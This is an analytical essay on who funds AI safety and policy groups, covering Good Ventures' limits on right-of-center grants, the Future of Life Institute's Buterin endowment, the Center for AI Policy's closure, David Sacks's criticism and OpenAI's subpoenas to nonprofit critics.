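That restriction became public almost by accident. On November 14, Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance at Open Philanthropy, published clarifications about its AI grants in *lukeprog's Quick takes* (lukeprog, 2024). He called AI policy work with conservative audiences "especially urgent and neglected" and wrote that Open Philanthropy regularly recommended such work "to several funders". A reader noticed that the sentence did not mention Good Ventures. Five days later, Muehlhauser confirmed that the foundation had told his team "some time ago" that it wasn't the right funder for "some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy".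 He described the boundaries as fuzzy and thought they might shift.

According to an October 1, 2025 update under Berger's post, Good Ventures would consider "a wider range of recommendations in right-of-center AI policy" case by case. The record therefore indicates that Good Ventures had imposed a partial restriction by November 2024. It does not show when the restriction began or whether it was part of the June decision.

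### What is known only second hand

Oliver Habryka made a much broader claim, that Open Philanthropy would not fund anything "even slightly right of center in any policy work". Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the discussion forum LessWrong. He had good contacts at Open Philanthropy after years of dealing with its staff, but also a grievance, because it had stopped funding Lightcone. Muehlhauser said the real boundaries were "pretty far from" this description.

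Forum users argued about the claim that same month in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*. One user replied only, "This is false." Habryka answered that several people in or close to Open Philanthropy seemed to agree that it was "very hesitant to fund anything right-coded". Hesitation is a weaker claim than refusal, and outsiders can't check his account because he did not name the people.

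Habryka later gave a longer account on a podcast. According to the summary in *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, he thought Moskovitz had become more worried about reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. In his account, a grant then had to be *obviously* low-risk because staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. Open Philanthropy declined to record its own episode and sent a written response. Politico's report on the congressional fellows appeared in October 2023, within the period Habryka described. The press attacks may have contributed to the change, but the timing is the only evidence that they did.

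### The reasons Moskovitz gave

Moskovitz explained the June decision at length in the comments under Berger's post. He later deleted his account, so the comments now appear as anonymous. He wrote mostly about animal welfare, digital minds and the rationalist community, a movement centered on LessWrong that overlaps with effective altruism. He did not mention right-of-center policy groups, though his reasons may have applied to them too.

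He wrote in the thread that energy, attention, stress and political influence were all "more finite than capital", and that every cause used up some of each. As an example of a burden he was willing to bear, he gave "anxiety about potential retribution from our national political work", which he called a stressful side hustle.

Reputation also mattered, but Moskovitz thought "PR risk" was too narrow a description. A commenter guessed that he and Tuna had strong views about grants that harmed their public standing or were generally "weird". Moskovitz called this basically right, but withdrew the remark after readers took it to mean public relations alone.

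He also felt responsible for what his grantees did, writing, "I can't divorce myself from responsibility for them, reputationally or otherwise." He no longer wanted to discover that he had funded a platform for someone he loathed. This was a complaint about the rationalist community's tolerance of fringe opinions, and it sounds more like a moral objection than a worry about headlines. It is weak evidence of how he saw a conservative think tank with a paper on AI safety testing. Much of the forum debate conflated such think tanks with the fringe opinions by calling both "right-coded".

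Moskovitz's best example was a 2019 Good Ventures grant to a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's controversial district attorney. He described the funded work as totally unrelated and had not voted for Boudin, but people in the city still reviled him and his wife as Boudin's backers, and a public statement hardly changed that. He had once suggested giving an endowment to an independent grantmaker so that he could tell critics he didn't control its choices. His team told him this was naive because critics would hold him responsible anyway.

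The network argument puts pressure on the donor as well as the grantees. If critics treat everything a grantee does as the donor's work, the donor has a reason to fund only groups whose every action he could defend. For a donor active in Democratic politics, that probably excludes some conservative groups. The remaining groups would then look more like the partisan network the critics described.

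### How a donor's limits become the field's

AI safety lacked a pool of similar donors to which a group could turn if one of them disliked it. If one donor supplies 75% of the money, the upper estimate for longtermist causes around 2019, a group that this donor won't fund must compete for the other 25%. Open Philanthropy told applicants that it could pass strong proposals to more than 20 other philanthropists, but that each gave far less than it did and typically wanted to fund only a narrow subset of what it recommended.

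Habryka estimated that Good Ventures supplied at least 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser denied this, including for his own AI policy team, and Habryka conceded that the share there might be substantially lower. A conservative AI policy group probably had a better chance of funding from other donors than one would expect from the 95% estimate.

People who have to guess what a donor will refuse can rule out far more than the donor intended. Program staff may not propose a grant they expect to be refused. A founder who has heard that the largest funder avoids the right may start a different kind of organization, and an existing group may decide not to hire a Republican lobbyist. Moskovitz encouraged guessing by choosing to be "less legible", because he found that effective altruists fought over every detail he gave them. Jason, the reader who had noticed the gap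 in Muehlhauser's post, thought Good Ventures was entitled to refuse conservative groups but should be open about it, because people were planning careers around its money.

Moskovitz wrote in the thread that he didn't want this much power. He said his influence over Open Philanthropy came from its lack of other funders, and that he would happily leave its board. Habryka replied that Open Philanthropy had discouraged attempts to diversify funding and had declined to pay for Lightspeed Grants, a Lightcone project meant to help new donors give. Moskovitz accepted "a good deal of responsibility" for the lost time.

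### The right-of-center grantees

The clearest case is the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a right-leaning technology think tank. Open Philanthropy's *Foundation for American Innovation AI Safety Policy Advocacy* records a grant of $552,500 for policy research and advocacy to improve AI safety, which its *Foundation for American Innovation Exit Grant* dates to June 2023. In July 2024, a month after the announcement, FAI received another $423,500, about three-quarters of the earlier amount, to ease the transition. Good Ventures' *Foundation for American Innovation* also labels this an "exit grant". The grant record gives no reason for the exit, so the link to FAI's politics is inferred from the timing and from Muehlhauser's later statement.

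Open Philanthropy had also funded conservative and libertarian groups for work outside AI. Commenters in the thread on lost funding cited three grants for immigration work at the Niskanen Center, a centrist think tank with libertarian roots. They also cited a 2021 grant for criminal justice reform to the Nolan Center for Justice, part of the American Conservative Union, which runs CPAC. These grants disprove the claim that Open Philanthropy had never funded the right, but they don't show what it would fund on AI in 2024.

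One commenter gave an OpenAI model the spreadsheet of Open Philanthropy's 2024 grants and concluded that the spreadsheet contained no publicly available counterexample to Habryka's claim. The July grant to FAI is weak evidence of willingness to fund conservatives because it ended the funding relationship.

However, Muehlhauser wrote that Good Ventures "can and does directly fund lots of work" that engages with the right, and gave Horizon's fellows as an example. The foundation would pay for a nonpartisan fellowship that placed someone in a Republican senator's office, but not for some right-of-center groups. A donor may reasonably want to avoid paying for views he opposes, but a Republican office may trust a conservative think tank more than a visitor from a group whose main donor supports the other party.

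### The couple's gifts to Democrats

Moskovitz gave $38 million in 2024 to Future Forward, a super PAC that supported Kamala Harris, according to The Daily Signal's *AI Claims Political Neutrality*, which cites the Financial Times. That was nearly 39 times FAI's two grants combined. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that Moskovitz and his wife donate overwhelmingly to Democrats, citing OpenSecrets, which compiles Federal Election Commission records. *The $43 Billion Machine*, a hostile report from the Bull Moose Project, puts the Democratic share of Moskovitz's political giving at 100%.

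The couple's campaign gifts are legally separate from Good Ventures' grants, because a private foundation may not spend money on campaigns, but an article can still mention them side by side. The Daily Caller News Foundation described the couple's party giving and then the Horizon fellows in Heinrich's and Rounds's offices. A fellow working for Rounds, a Republican, is evidence against a partisan program, but readers who have just learned about the couple's party giving may take it to mean that Democrats have paid for someone inside a Republican office.

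Critics have also judged conservative groups by their donors. The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, reported "left-leaning cash" behind organizations that an AI developer had presented as neutral partners. One of its examples was $976,000 in two grants from Coefficient Giving to a think tank that the outlet acknowledged others place on the right. The sum exactly matches FAI's two grants. Because the criticism rested entirely on the donor's politics, the article did not need to show that FAI had taken a liberal position.

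Critics also point to the couple's other philanthropy. In 2026 Fox News reported criticism of Coefficient Giving for grants to groups that wanted to defund the police and to the Free Migration Project, which has called for abolishing Immigration and Customs Enforcement. An AI policy group has no say in such grants, but a Republican staffer who knows nothing else about the group may judge it by them.

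### Who else would pay

Muehlhauser believed that right-of-center policy work on catastrophic AI risk was short of organizations rather than money. He estimated that other donors had "millions (maybe tens of millions)" of dollars available for it, but his team had searched for years and found only a few proposals that it considered good enough.

Habryka didn't believe this, and thought Muehlhauser rarely met the people who could do the work. The shortage also depends partly on the funding, because few people will leave a job to found a conservative AI group if they think the largest donor will refuse them. A donor's known or rumored reluctance therefore reduces the number of proposals its staff receive. Muehlhauser may have described the applications accurately and still underestimated how much Good Ventures had influenced them.

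Jaan Tallinn was the most obvious alternative funder. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) sorts its recommendations by whether applicants targeted "fairness", "freedom", both or neither. Applications for freedom alone received $1.11 million of about $34.3 million, or 3%, while those targeting both goals received $10.71 million. The figures show an effort to reach beyond one set of values, but they do not show how much Republicans received, because a conservative group could have applied under any of the headings.

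By 2026, Republican outreach was also receiving money linked to an AI company. Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) group whose only publicly disclosed donor was Anthropic, was funding a Republican PAC called Defending Our Values, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*.

### The Center for AI Policy runs out of money

The Center for AI Policy shows what could happen to a group that the field's donors decided not to support. The 501(c)(4) organization, founded in June 2023, openly lobbied Congress for binding safety laws. Its main proposal would have required private audits of the most advanced AI models and let a small government office block a model's release if an audit was inadequate. In April 2025 it revised the proposal to rely less on bureaucracy, hoping to appeal to Republicans. One of its lobbyists had been legislative director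 for a Republican congressman.

In May 2025 Jason Green-Lowe, executive director of the Center for AI Policy, published an appeal for money on the EA Forum. The center had ten employees, needed about $1.6 million a year and had roughly $150,000 left, enough for little more than a month. It had held 406 meetings with congressional offices in under two years. Some donors had written six-figure checks in 2024 after a half-hour video call, but the center's funding fell by more than half in 2025.

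Green-Lowe listed eight sources that had turned the center down, including Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and MIRI. By his account, none offered a specific criticism of its work. Some told him that they had better opportunities or no longer thought politics was effective, and others that they had heard from third parties that the center was not worth funding. The last answer suggests that these were not eight independent decisions, because donors with separate money can all reject a group over one bad report if they ask the same people for advice.

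The right-of-center restriction did not cause the center's financial trouble, and the center did not depend on Good Ventures' money. A commenter on Green-Lowe's appeal said that Tallinn had been one of its backers. But the Survival and Flourishing Fund had announced that it would limit grants to 501(c)(4) groups, and Green-Lowe did not expect any payment from it before September, which was too late to keep the center open.

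Another commenter, who worked in government relations, thought that coverage such as Politico's had made it riskier for well-known donors to support federal policy work, but did not know whether this had affected the center's funders. The center's weaknesses alone could explain their decision. None of its four founding volunteers had political experience, and much of that team left soon after the first professionals arrived. People familiar with the funding blamed the center's mistakes, especially hasty hiring, more than opposition to advocacy.

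The appeal failed. The Center for AI Policy's staff reported in *AI Policy Weekly #77* that they had spent their last normal week finishing projects, including a cost estimate for their model law. Congress lost one of the few groups that asked it directly for mandatory rules. The group had also been the main sponsor of the proposal to win over Republicans with private auditors, published weeks earlier.

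### Did the withdrawal hurt or help with Republicans?

Critics of the withdrawal think it damaged the field's credibility at the worst moment. The timing supports them, since Good Ventures made FAI's exit grant four months before the 2024 election. Conservative groups take years to build relationships, so money that arrived after the election could not have bought the same access. Muehlhauser himself thought most people in AI policy were left of center and had left-of-center contacts, which made the few conservative groups unusually valuable.

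The sums were small, however. FAI's two grants came to less than $1 million, and FAI had other large donors, including the Hewlett Foundation. No public evidence shows that a Republican official rejected a safety proposal because Good Ventures had left a think tank. Any larger loss would be conservative groups that were never founded, which would not appear in grant records.

A more favorable interpretation is that conservative groups were better off without the couple's name. Muehlhauser had seen organizations that could achieve more when their money came mostly or entirely from other donors. A new group that has never taken Good Ventures' money can give a Republican office a simple answer about who funds it. But the group must still find another donor, and the withdrawal did little for groups that had already accepted a grant. The Daily Signal was still holding the donor's politics against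 FAI at least 16 months after the exit grant, since it used the name Coefficient Giving, which did not exist until November 2025.

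## 2021 to 2026: the Future of Life Institute's cryptocurrency endowment

In 2021 Vitalik Buterin gave the Future of Life Institute (FLI) cryptocurrency that its tax return valued at about $665 million. While other AI safety groups tried to guess what Good Ventures would still fund, FLI relied on this gift and could take positions without worrying about whether a grantmaker would renew its funding. However, critics soon added Buterin to their lists of billionaires.

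According to the EA Forum, Jaan Tallinn, the physicist Max Tegmark and three others founded FLI in 2014, and Open Philanthropy has given it $1.9 million. FLI was small before Buterin's gift. It received $13.5 million in contributions from 2014 to 2020, according to the tax returns in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*. In 2020 it spent $469,000 and paid no salaries.

### From joke coins to dollars

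The gift began as a marketing stunt. In August 2020 the anonymous founder of the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu sent Buterin half of all its coins, Fortune (2021) reported. The founder wrote that the coin would survive as long as Buterin didn't sell. By spring 2021 Buterin's coins were worth more than $1 billion on paper.

Buterin expected the bubble to burst and hurried to dispose of his coins. He later recalled phoning his stepmother in Canada and asking her to read out a 78-digit number kept in his closet, which he had to add to another number in his backpack. According to MEXC's *Shiba Inu’s shib created a $1 billion AI war chest*, a repost of a CoinDesk article, he then sold what he could for ether, Ethereum's currency, and gave $50 million to GiveWell. He split the remaining coins equally between CryptoRelief, a fund for India's COVID-19 crisis, and FLI.

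*How Effective Altruists Influenced Vitalik Buterin to donate $1 Billion* traces a Facebook discussion in which effective altruists proposed asking Buterin to cash out and donate to their causes, days before he did. One of them contacted Buterin's father. But the member who made the proposal wasn't sure the group could claim any credit, so the discussion is weak evidence that the movement engineered the gift. MIRI also received 1,050 ether, worth about $3.8 million at the price Fortune gave that week. That was roughly the same as Open Philanthropy's three-year grant to MIRI in 2017.

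A large holder usually can't sell coins for their full value on paper (the latest price multiplied by the number of coins), because each sale uses up buyers and pushes the price down. Shiba Inu fell 33% after Buterin's donation, cutting its total market value by nearly $4 billion. He thought FLI would cash out $10 million to $25 million, but it got roughly $500 million.

FLI's tax returns are consistent with that figure. The 2021 return, as reproduced by Intellispect, lists $665.9 million in non-cash gifts and a loss of $123.6 million on asset sales. FLI lost another $90.0 million on sales in 2022. The coins brought in about $542 million if only the 2021 loss came from them, or about $452 million if both losses did. The returns give only yearly totals, but FLI had apparently converted most of the gift by the end of 2021, when it held $78 million in cash and $335 million in securities. It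 also held $124 million in unspecified "other assets", which may have included unsold coins.

Politico reported on the gift in 2024, and critics have generally used its paper value since. Weiss-Blatt's higher totals for the field include that value, so if Buterin's figure is right, they overstate the field's funding by about $165 million, regardless of how FLI spent the money.

### Where the money went

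The table draws on the returns and on accounts that FLI filed with the German parliament's lobby register, the latest of which are its *Financial Statements* for 2025.

| Year | Contributions received | Grants to other organizations and people | Spending on FLI's own work | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $670.5 million | $13.5 million | $2.5 million | $537.1 million |
| 2022 | $0.02 million | $372.7 million | $6.3 million | $11.6 million |
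| 2023 | $4.9 million | $9.2 million | $7.1 million | $1.2 million |
| 2024 | $21.1 million | $7.3 million | $10.1 million | $5.1 million |
| 2025 | $45.2 million | $26.7 million | $19.5 million | $4.3 million |

FLI moved much of the $379 million it spent in 2022 to organizations that its own leaders ran, rather than spending it all on AI policy. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, a profile for grant seekers, lists $162.6 million to establish the Lightcone Foundation (which is separate from Oliver Habryka's Lightcone Infrastructure) and $25.0 million to establish the Future of Life Foundation. Kindora dates both grants to 2025, but Lightcone's tax return, reproduced by Siviq, shows the $162.6 million arriving in 2022. The two transfers make up about half of that year's grants. Kindora's list does not identify who received most of the other $185 million, which may be a gap in its data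 rather than in FLI's disclosure.

Lightcone has since sent $70.5 million back to FLI: $4.25 million in 2023, $21.05 million in 2024 and $45.2 million in 2025. FLI looks like a modest charity on its latest balance sheet, with only $4.3 million, but according to its *Finances* page, "funds functioning as an endowment" cover its costs. Lightcone was the single donor that FLI's auditors recorded as supplying 99% of its 2025 revenue.

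These transfers make it easy to count money more than once. A dollar that went from FLI to Lightcone, back to FLI and then to a university appears as a grant three times. Weiss-Blatt's October 2026 map shows about $486 million for the FLI network but includes a caveat that transfers do not prove spending. The caveat matters because FLI spent only about $46 million on its own work from 2021 to 2025, less than a tenth of that total.

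Some of the grants also had little to do with AI. FLI gave $1.1 million to launch Wise Ancestors, a platform for conserving biodiversity, and $620,000 through one intermediary for research on the consequences of nuclear war. Other recipients belonged to the field that critics were mapping. In 2024 a $2.5 million grant supported five projects, including the advocacy group Encode and Tarbell, the journalism fellowship that The Dossier had traced to Moskovitz. FLI also gave $161,865 to Good Ventures for a machine learning fellowship program. FLI and Moskovitz were financially independent of each other but sometimes funded the same work.

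### What FLI did with its independence

FLI spent a growing share of the money on persuading the public. It spent $1.0 million on marketing and communications in 2023 and $1.9 million in 2024, according to its *Audited Financial Statements*, and $5.8 million in 2025. The Center for AI Policy closed in 2025 because it lacked about $1.6 million a year, less than a third of what FLI spent on marketing and communications that year.

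FLI spent far less on direct lobbying. Its 2024 return, on Siviq, lists $278,000 in lobbying fees, 1.6% of its spending. It also paid $1.1 million to Bryson Gillette, a communications firm, and $439,000 to the law firm Dentons for strategic and lobbying advice. Critics can reasonably call FLI a political organization if "political" includes campaigns to change public opinion.

The best-known product of FLI's independence is the March 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Having its own money probably mattered more for FLI's freedom to publish the letter than for covering its cost, since FLI's total marketing spending that year was under $1 million. FLI did not have to worry about whether a funder with ties to OpenAI and Anthropic would object. Two months later, the Center for AI Safety, which depended heavily on Open Philanthropy, released a statement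 that warned of extinction but did not ask for a pause or any particular law.

The comparison with the Center for AI Safety shows only that FLI could ask for a pause without risking a grant. It doesn't establish that Open Philanthropy's money made the Center more cautious. Eliezer Yudkowsky went much further than FLI that spring, even though his institute had taken millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy, and the organizers of the Center's statement may have kept it short so that more people would sign.

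FLI has also worked across party lines. It supported a "pro-human AI declaration", which Buterin said "unites conservatives, progressives and libertarians". FLI could approach conservatives without Good Ventures' permission, whatever Good Ventures thought of right-of-center advocacy. It is harder to know whether conservatives trusted FLI more because of this independence.

The endowment also lets FLI turn money down. FLI accepts nothing from governments, large technology companies or companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. On its finance page, FLI lists Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI among the companies it refuses, although Musk paid for its first grant program. This policy would be much harder for a group that had to raise money for its budget every year.

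### Dependence on a different donor

FLI escaped dependence on Moskovitz by coming to depend on Buterin. His gift makes up about 97% of the money FLI raised from outside its own network between 2014 and 2025, or about 96% if the coins are valued at the $500 million that Buterin said they fetched. FLI's effective number of funders is therefore about 1.1, only slightly above CSET's 1.04 in its early years.

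Its finance page states that FLI "continually seeks to diversify" and has received more than 1,800 donations. The number of donations is a poor guide to independence when one of them is this large, and income from everyone else has been shrinking:

- In 2023 FLI raised $624,714 from outside its network, and $600,000 of that came from one person, according to InfluenceWatch.
- In 2024 it raised about $87,000.
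- In 2025 it raised about $37,000, less than 0.1% of what it spent.

FLI did little fundraising in those years because it had no pressing need to. This is one way an endowment can keep a group from building a broader donor base.

Such a lopsided record would normally make it hard to pass the public support test, but FLI's 2025 audit classifies it under section 509(a)(3) of the tax code, which covers "supporting organizations". These count as public charities because of their ties to another charity, so they don't have to show broad public support of their own.

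Buterin's money also did little to change the critics' argument. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reported that Weiss-Blatt traced much of the field's funding to a small circle of donors, namely Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried. A second large donor with his own views should weaken the claim that one couple controls the field, but critics could count him among a handful of rich men who control it, and FLI's independence from Good Ventures doesn't rebut that claim.

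### What Buterin said about the gift

On March 13, 2026, Buterin published a long post on X about FLI. He wrote that people kept mentioning his donation and "connecting me to various policy actions that they take", as quoted in EtherWorld's *Vitalik Addresses Online Claims About His FLI Donation*. He said he had not directed those actions and did not agree with all of them.

By his account, FLI won him over in 2021 with a plan that covered biological, nuclear and AI risks, along with work on peace and on helping people find the truth. It later made cultural and political action its main method. He said FLI attributed the change to the rapid approach of artificial general intelligence and the need for somebody to counter the big AI companies' lobbying budgets.

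Buterin had three main objections to the new approach:

1. **Backlash.** He worried that political campaigns with "big money pools" could turn people against the cause and produce solutions that were "both authoritarian and fragile", according to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety*.
2. **Weak safeguards.** FLI wanted AI models and machines that synthesize biological material to refuse dangerous requests. Users can get around such refusals, for example by retraining a model. Buterin feared that advocates would respond by trying to ban open-source AI, and then by helping one "good-guy" company dominate the world.
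3. **Exemptions.** Governments that restrict a dangerous technology usually exempt their national security agencies, and he considered those agencies a source of the danger.

The second objection depends on a chain of events that FLI hasn't endorsed. Someone can favor refusals as one layer of protection without wanting to ban open models, though the pressure Buterin describes is real if refusals are the only layer. He also praised the pro-human declaration and FLI's research on how to keep AI from concentrating power. His own recent funding follows a different strategy, with about $40 million for secure hardware and other defensive technology.

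The post is good evidence against the network argument's second step, that a common funder controls its grantees. Buterin, who provided nearly all of FLI's money, opposed its main strategy and told it so several times, but could not stop it. However, his gift was unconditional, so he had given up his means of control at the start. His case is therefore weak evidence about a funder who decides every two years whether to renew a grant.

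Moskovitz's team told him that critics would blame him even if he endowed an independent grantmaker, and Buterin's experience also supports that view. Buterin had made roughly that kind of gift, and five years later people were still attributing FLI's policies to him and he felt the need to deny it.

### An endowment compared with annual grants

An endowment protects a group best against a donor's change of mind. FLI lost none of the money it already had when Buterin disagreed with it, and its spending had more than doubled in 2025. The Foundation for American Innovation had no such protection when Good Ventures stopped funding it. Buterin's post could still hurt FLI, since opponents can now quote its largest donor against it, and he seems unlikely to give again.

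Exposure to asset prices is a bigger problem for the Future of Life Institute (FLI) than for a group that lives on annual grants. FLI's *Statements of Financial Position* record an investment loss of $150.8 million in 2022, or 28% of its net assets at the start of that year. A group that lives on annual grants bears such losses only indirectly, when the donor's fortune falls and the next grant is smaller or never comes, as happened to FTX's grantees. FLI avoided the worst risk by selling its memecoin holdings quickly instead of waiting for a better price.

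The money may not last very long. Kindora's profile of Lightcone lists $174.4 million, apparently the foundation's total assets. If Lightcone kept paying FLI $45.2 million a year, its 2025 rate, that sum would run out in just under four years, ignoring investment returns and grants to others. An endowment meant to last forever might pay out 5% a year, or $8.7 million. FLI's other affiliates may hold more money, but at the 2025 rate Lightcone's funds look more like a large reserve that FLI is spending down than a permanent endowment. Spending it down is sensible for people who think the next few years will decide how AI turns out, but it means FLI may have to look for new donors fairly soon.

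The clearest advantage of annual grants is accountability. A funder who must approve each renewal can stop paying for bad work, even if the same power makes grantees nervous about disagreeing. FLI faces no such outside check. In 2022 all four directors of Lightcone also sat on FLI's board, so the people who asked for the money were largely the people who approved it. Lightcone's return listed only one of the four as independent and disclosed that its president and treasurer were relatives. FLI paid board members about $804,000 in salary and consulting fees in 2025.

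None of this is evidence of wrongdoing. FLI discloses the payments, has a conflict-of-interest policy and gets its accounts audited every year. According to its 2024 return, independent directors set the pay. But outsiders who dislike what they read in the accounts can do very little about it. Buterin could only complain, first in private and then on X, because he has no formal or informal role in FLI's decisions, according to its finance page. By contrast, Tallinn, who has also donated, votes as one of five directors.

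## 2025: the White House and OpenAI question who pays the safety groups

Senator Cruz asked in 2024 who was paying for AI policy work, but he could not make anyone answer. In 2025, people with more power asked the same question. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, used Weiss-Blatt's map of the field to explain why Americans distrust AI. OpenAI, which was fighting a lawsuit in which it could demand documents from outsiders, demanded that its nonprofit critics name all their donors.

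### Sacks and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Sacks built up to the accusation over several months. Earlier in 2025, after Barack Obama shared an article about AI and job losses, Sacks told Republicans that this was part of an influence operation by "Effective Altruist" billionaires who had long funded left-wing causes. In August he attacked "doomer" narratives and argued that humans were still in control of AI (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*). In October he accused Anthropic of using fear to get rules that would favor it, and blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

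In November Sacks wrote on X that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured the public's distrust of AI, Roytburg reported. He cited research by Weiss-Blatt, who put the donors' spending at more than $1 billion and named Open Philanthropy as "by far" the largest of them. Sacks argued that Open Philanthropy had paid for a worldwide publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI. As evidence that this "propaganda money" had worked, he pointed to polling in which 83% of Chinese respondents and 39% of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

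Weiss-Blatt had argued that the field was "top down", not grassroots. Sacks made a much bigger claim, because a few donors can pay for most of a field without changing what 260 million American adults think.

An Open Philanthropy spokesperson told Roytburg that AI could speed up science and economic growth but also posed "unprecedented risks", and that leaders across the political spectrum shared this view. The organization supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage those risks. This was a reasonable answer to the charge of doom-mongering, but it did not address Open Philanthropy's share of the field's money, the best-supported part of Sacks's post.

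Matthew Adelstein, a college student who writes about effective altruism, replied more directly. He said most people worried about cheating, bias and job loss, while the billionaires talked about extinction. He also said that wealthy people's belief in a risk was no argument against it. That is true, but his first point is more useful for testing Sacks's claim about where the public's distrust came from.

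### Could grants have caused the distrust?

The polling that Sacks cited can't separate the effect of grants from other differences between China and the United States, such as their governments, news media, job markets and recent experience of economic growth. Some Chinese respondents may also hesitate to criticize a technology that their government promotes. Chinese opinion is therefore a poor guide to what Americans would have thought without the grants, which Sacks would need to know to blame donors for the 44-point gap.

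Sacks's own later remarks make the explanation less likely. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, he said optimism about AI was "a lot lower" in Western countries generally, according to Fortune (2026). If so, people are also pessimistic in many countries that received much less of the donors' money. Grants may still have had some effect, since the donors also funded some groups abroad, such as Good Ancestors in Australia. But if grants were the main cause, pessimism should tend to be highest in the countries with the most grant-funded advocacy per person, and comparing only China with the United States can't test that.

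The poll question also combined every kind of harm, so someone who expects to lose a job to AI and someone who expects AI to kill everyone could give the same answer. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reported a finding by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety. Seismic found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships. Seismic has a reason to find that the public needs more information about extinction, so the result would be more convincing if a neutral pollster repeated it. Still, it fits Adelstein's account better than Sacks's, because if a decade of grants had shaped public opinion, the danger the donors cared about most should not have ranked last.

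People have ordinary reasons to fear unemployment from AI, including warnings from the companies that build it. Sacks could still say that warnings about job losses were part of the same campaign, as he had suggested after Obama's post, but if every worry about AI is attributed to the donors, no survey could disprove his theory.

The $1 billion is also a poor measure of spending on persuasion, for the same reasons as Weiss-Blatt's earlier totals. FLI spent less than 1% of that amount on marketing and communications from 2023 to 2025. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the donors aimed at elite institutions instead of the general public for most of the past decade.

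That has begun to change, and Sacks has a better case with the newer campaigns, because money evidently can buy a large audience for warnings about AI. The videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British nonprofit, got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026. One paid collaboration with a YouTube creator in 2025 got 1.6 million, and an episode it sponsored of the science show SciShow got 1.8 million. FLI has funded 30 media projects since it started a program for them in 2025, and planned to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week program in California, required its content creators to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society.

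That audience is still small compared with the country. ControlAI's two sponsored videos together drew 3.4 million views. If each view had come from a different American adult, the videos would have reached about 1.3% of the adult population, and nearly four in five of those viewers would have had to change their minds to move a national poll by one percentage point. News coverage and conversation could spread the message further, but much of this paid work probably came too late to affect the polling that Sacks cited. At least some of the money for it also did not come from Moskovitz, since FLI funded its media work from Buterin's gift.

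Better evidence would have to connect exposure to a change in opinion:

- **Repeated surveys.** Pollsters could ask Americans the same questions every year and see whether fear of extinction rose faster than fear of job loss as spending grew.
- **Experiments.** Researchers could show a sponsored video to a random half of a group, show the other half something unrelated, and compare their opinions a month later.
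- **Regional comparisons.** If a campaign advertised heavily in some cities and not in similar ones nearby, opinion should have moved more where it advertised.

A positive result from the second test would show that such videos can persuade people. To estimate how much of the country's distrust came from donors, researchers would also need to know how many people saw the videos.

### OpenAI's demand for donor lists

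OpenAI's inquiry into its critics' funding grew out of a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder who was trying to stop the company from restructuring its for-profit business. In counterclaims filed in April 2025, OpenAI (2025) alleged that Musk had left after the other founders refused to give him control or merge the organization into Tesla. It also accused him of harassment, which gave its lawyers grounds to seek evidence from third parties. Several nonprofits also opposed the restructuring, and OpenAI suspected that Musk or another competitor was backing them.

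*These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that at least seven nonprofits disclosed that they had received subpoenas. They included the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI) and FLI, which received its subpoena on October 2, after its president, Max Tegmark, received a personal one in August. More is known about what OpenAI asked the other five.

| Recipient | Its dispute with OpenAI | What OpenAI requested |
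|---|---|---|
| Encode, an AI policy group with three full-time staff | Opposed the restructuring and backed SB 53, a California AI safety law | All funders, with amounts and dates; documents on SB 53 and OpenAI's governance |
| The Midas Project, a watchdog with one employee | Helped publish a critical report and organized an open letter | All funders; documents on OpenAI's governance and investors |
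| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology | Joined a campaign against the restructuring | All funders; documents on two other California bills |
| Ekō, a campaign group | Ran a petition to protect OpenAI's nonprofit mission | All funders; documents on OpenAI's governance |
| San Francisco Foundation | Wanted California's attorney general to protect the nonprofit's assets | Links to Musk and to Meta and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg; documents on OpenAI's structure |

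The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #15*, reproduced the nine requests OpenAI sent to Encode. OpenAI asked for records of any gift from Musk, a request that thezvi considered fairly well targeted, though he harshly criticized the subpoenas. It also asked for the identity of everyone who had ever given Encode money, and for all documents about SB 53, including any about coordination with Musk. The law, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

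### A different billionaire

OpenAI was looking for links to Musk, and none of its nine requests to Encode mentioned Moskovitz, Good Ventures or Open Philanthropy. FLI had received only a tiny part of its income from Open Philanthropy. Field did not report any Moskovitz money at the other six recipients, though they may have had some. Tyler Johnston, the founder of The Midas Project, said Musk would have to be "very thrifty" to be its secret funder, because it had taken in less than $75,000 the previous year.

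The reasoning nevertheless resembled the network argument, because OpenAI inferred from the groups' shared position that they might have a common backer. It asked Encode about coordination with FLI as well as with Musk. Musk had once funded FLI, and FLI had supported Encode, but by then FLI was relying on Buterin's gift. These funding links are much too weak to show that Musk was directing Encode.

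OpenAI had even weaker evidence about CANI. It suspected a connection to Musk because CANI's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. The elderly couple who owned the house explained that their street used to be called Tesla Street.

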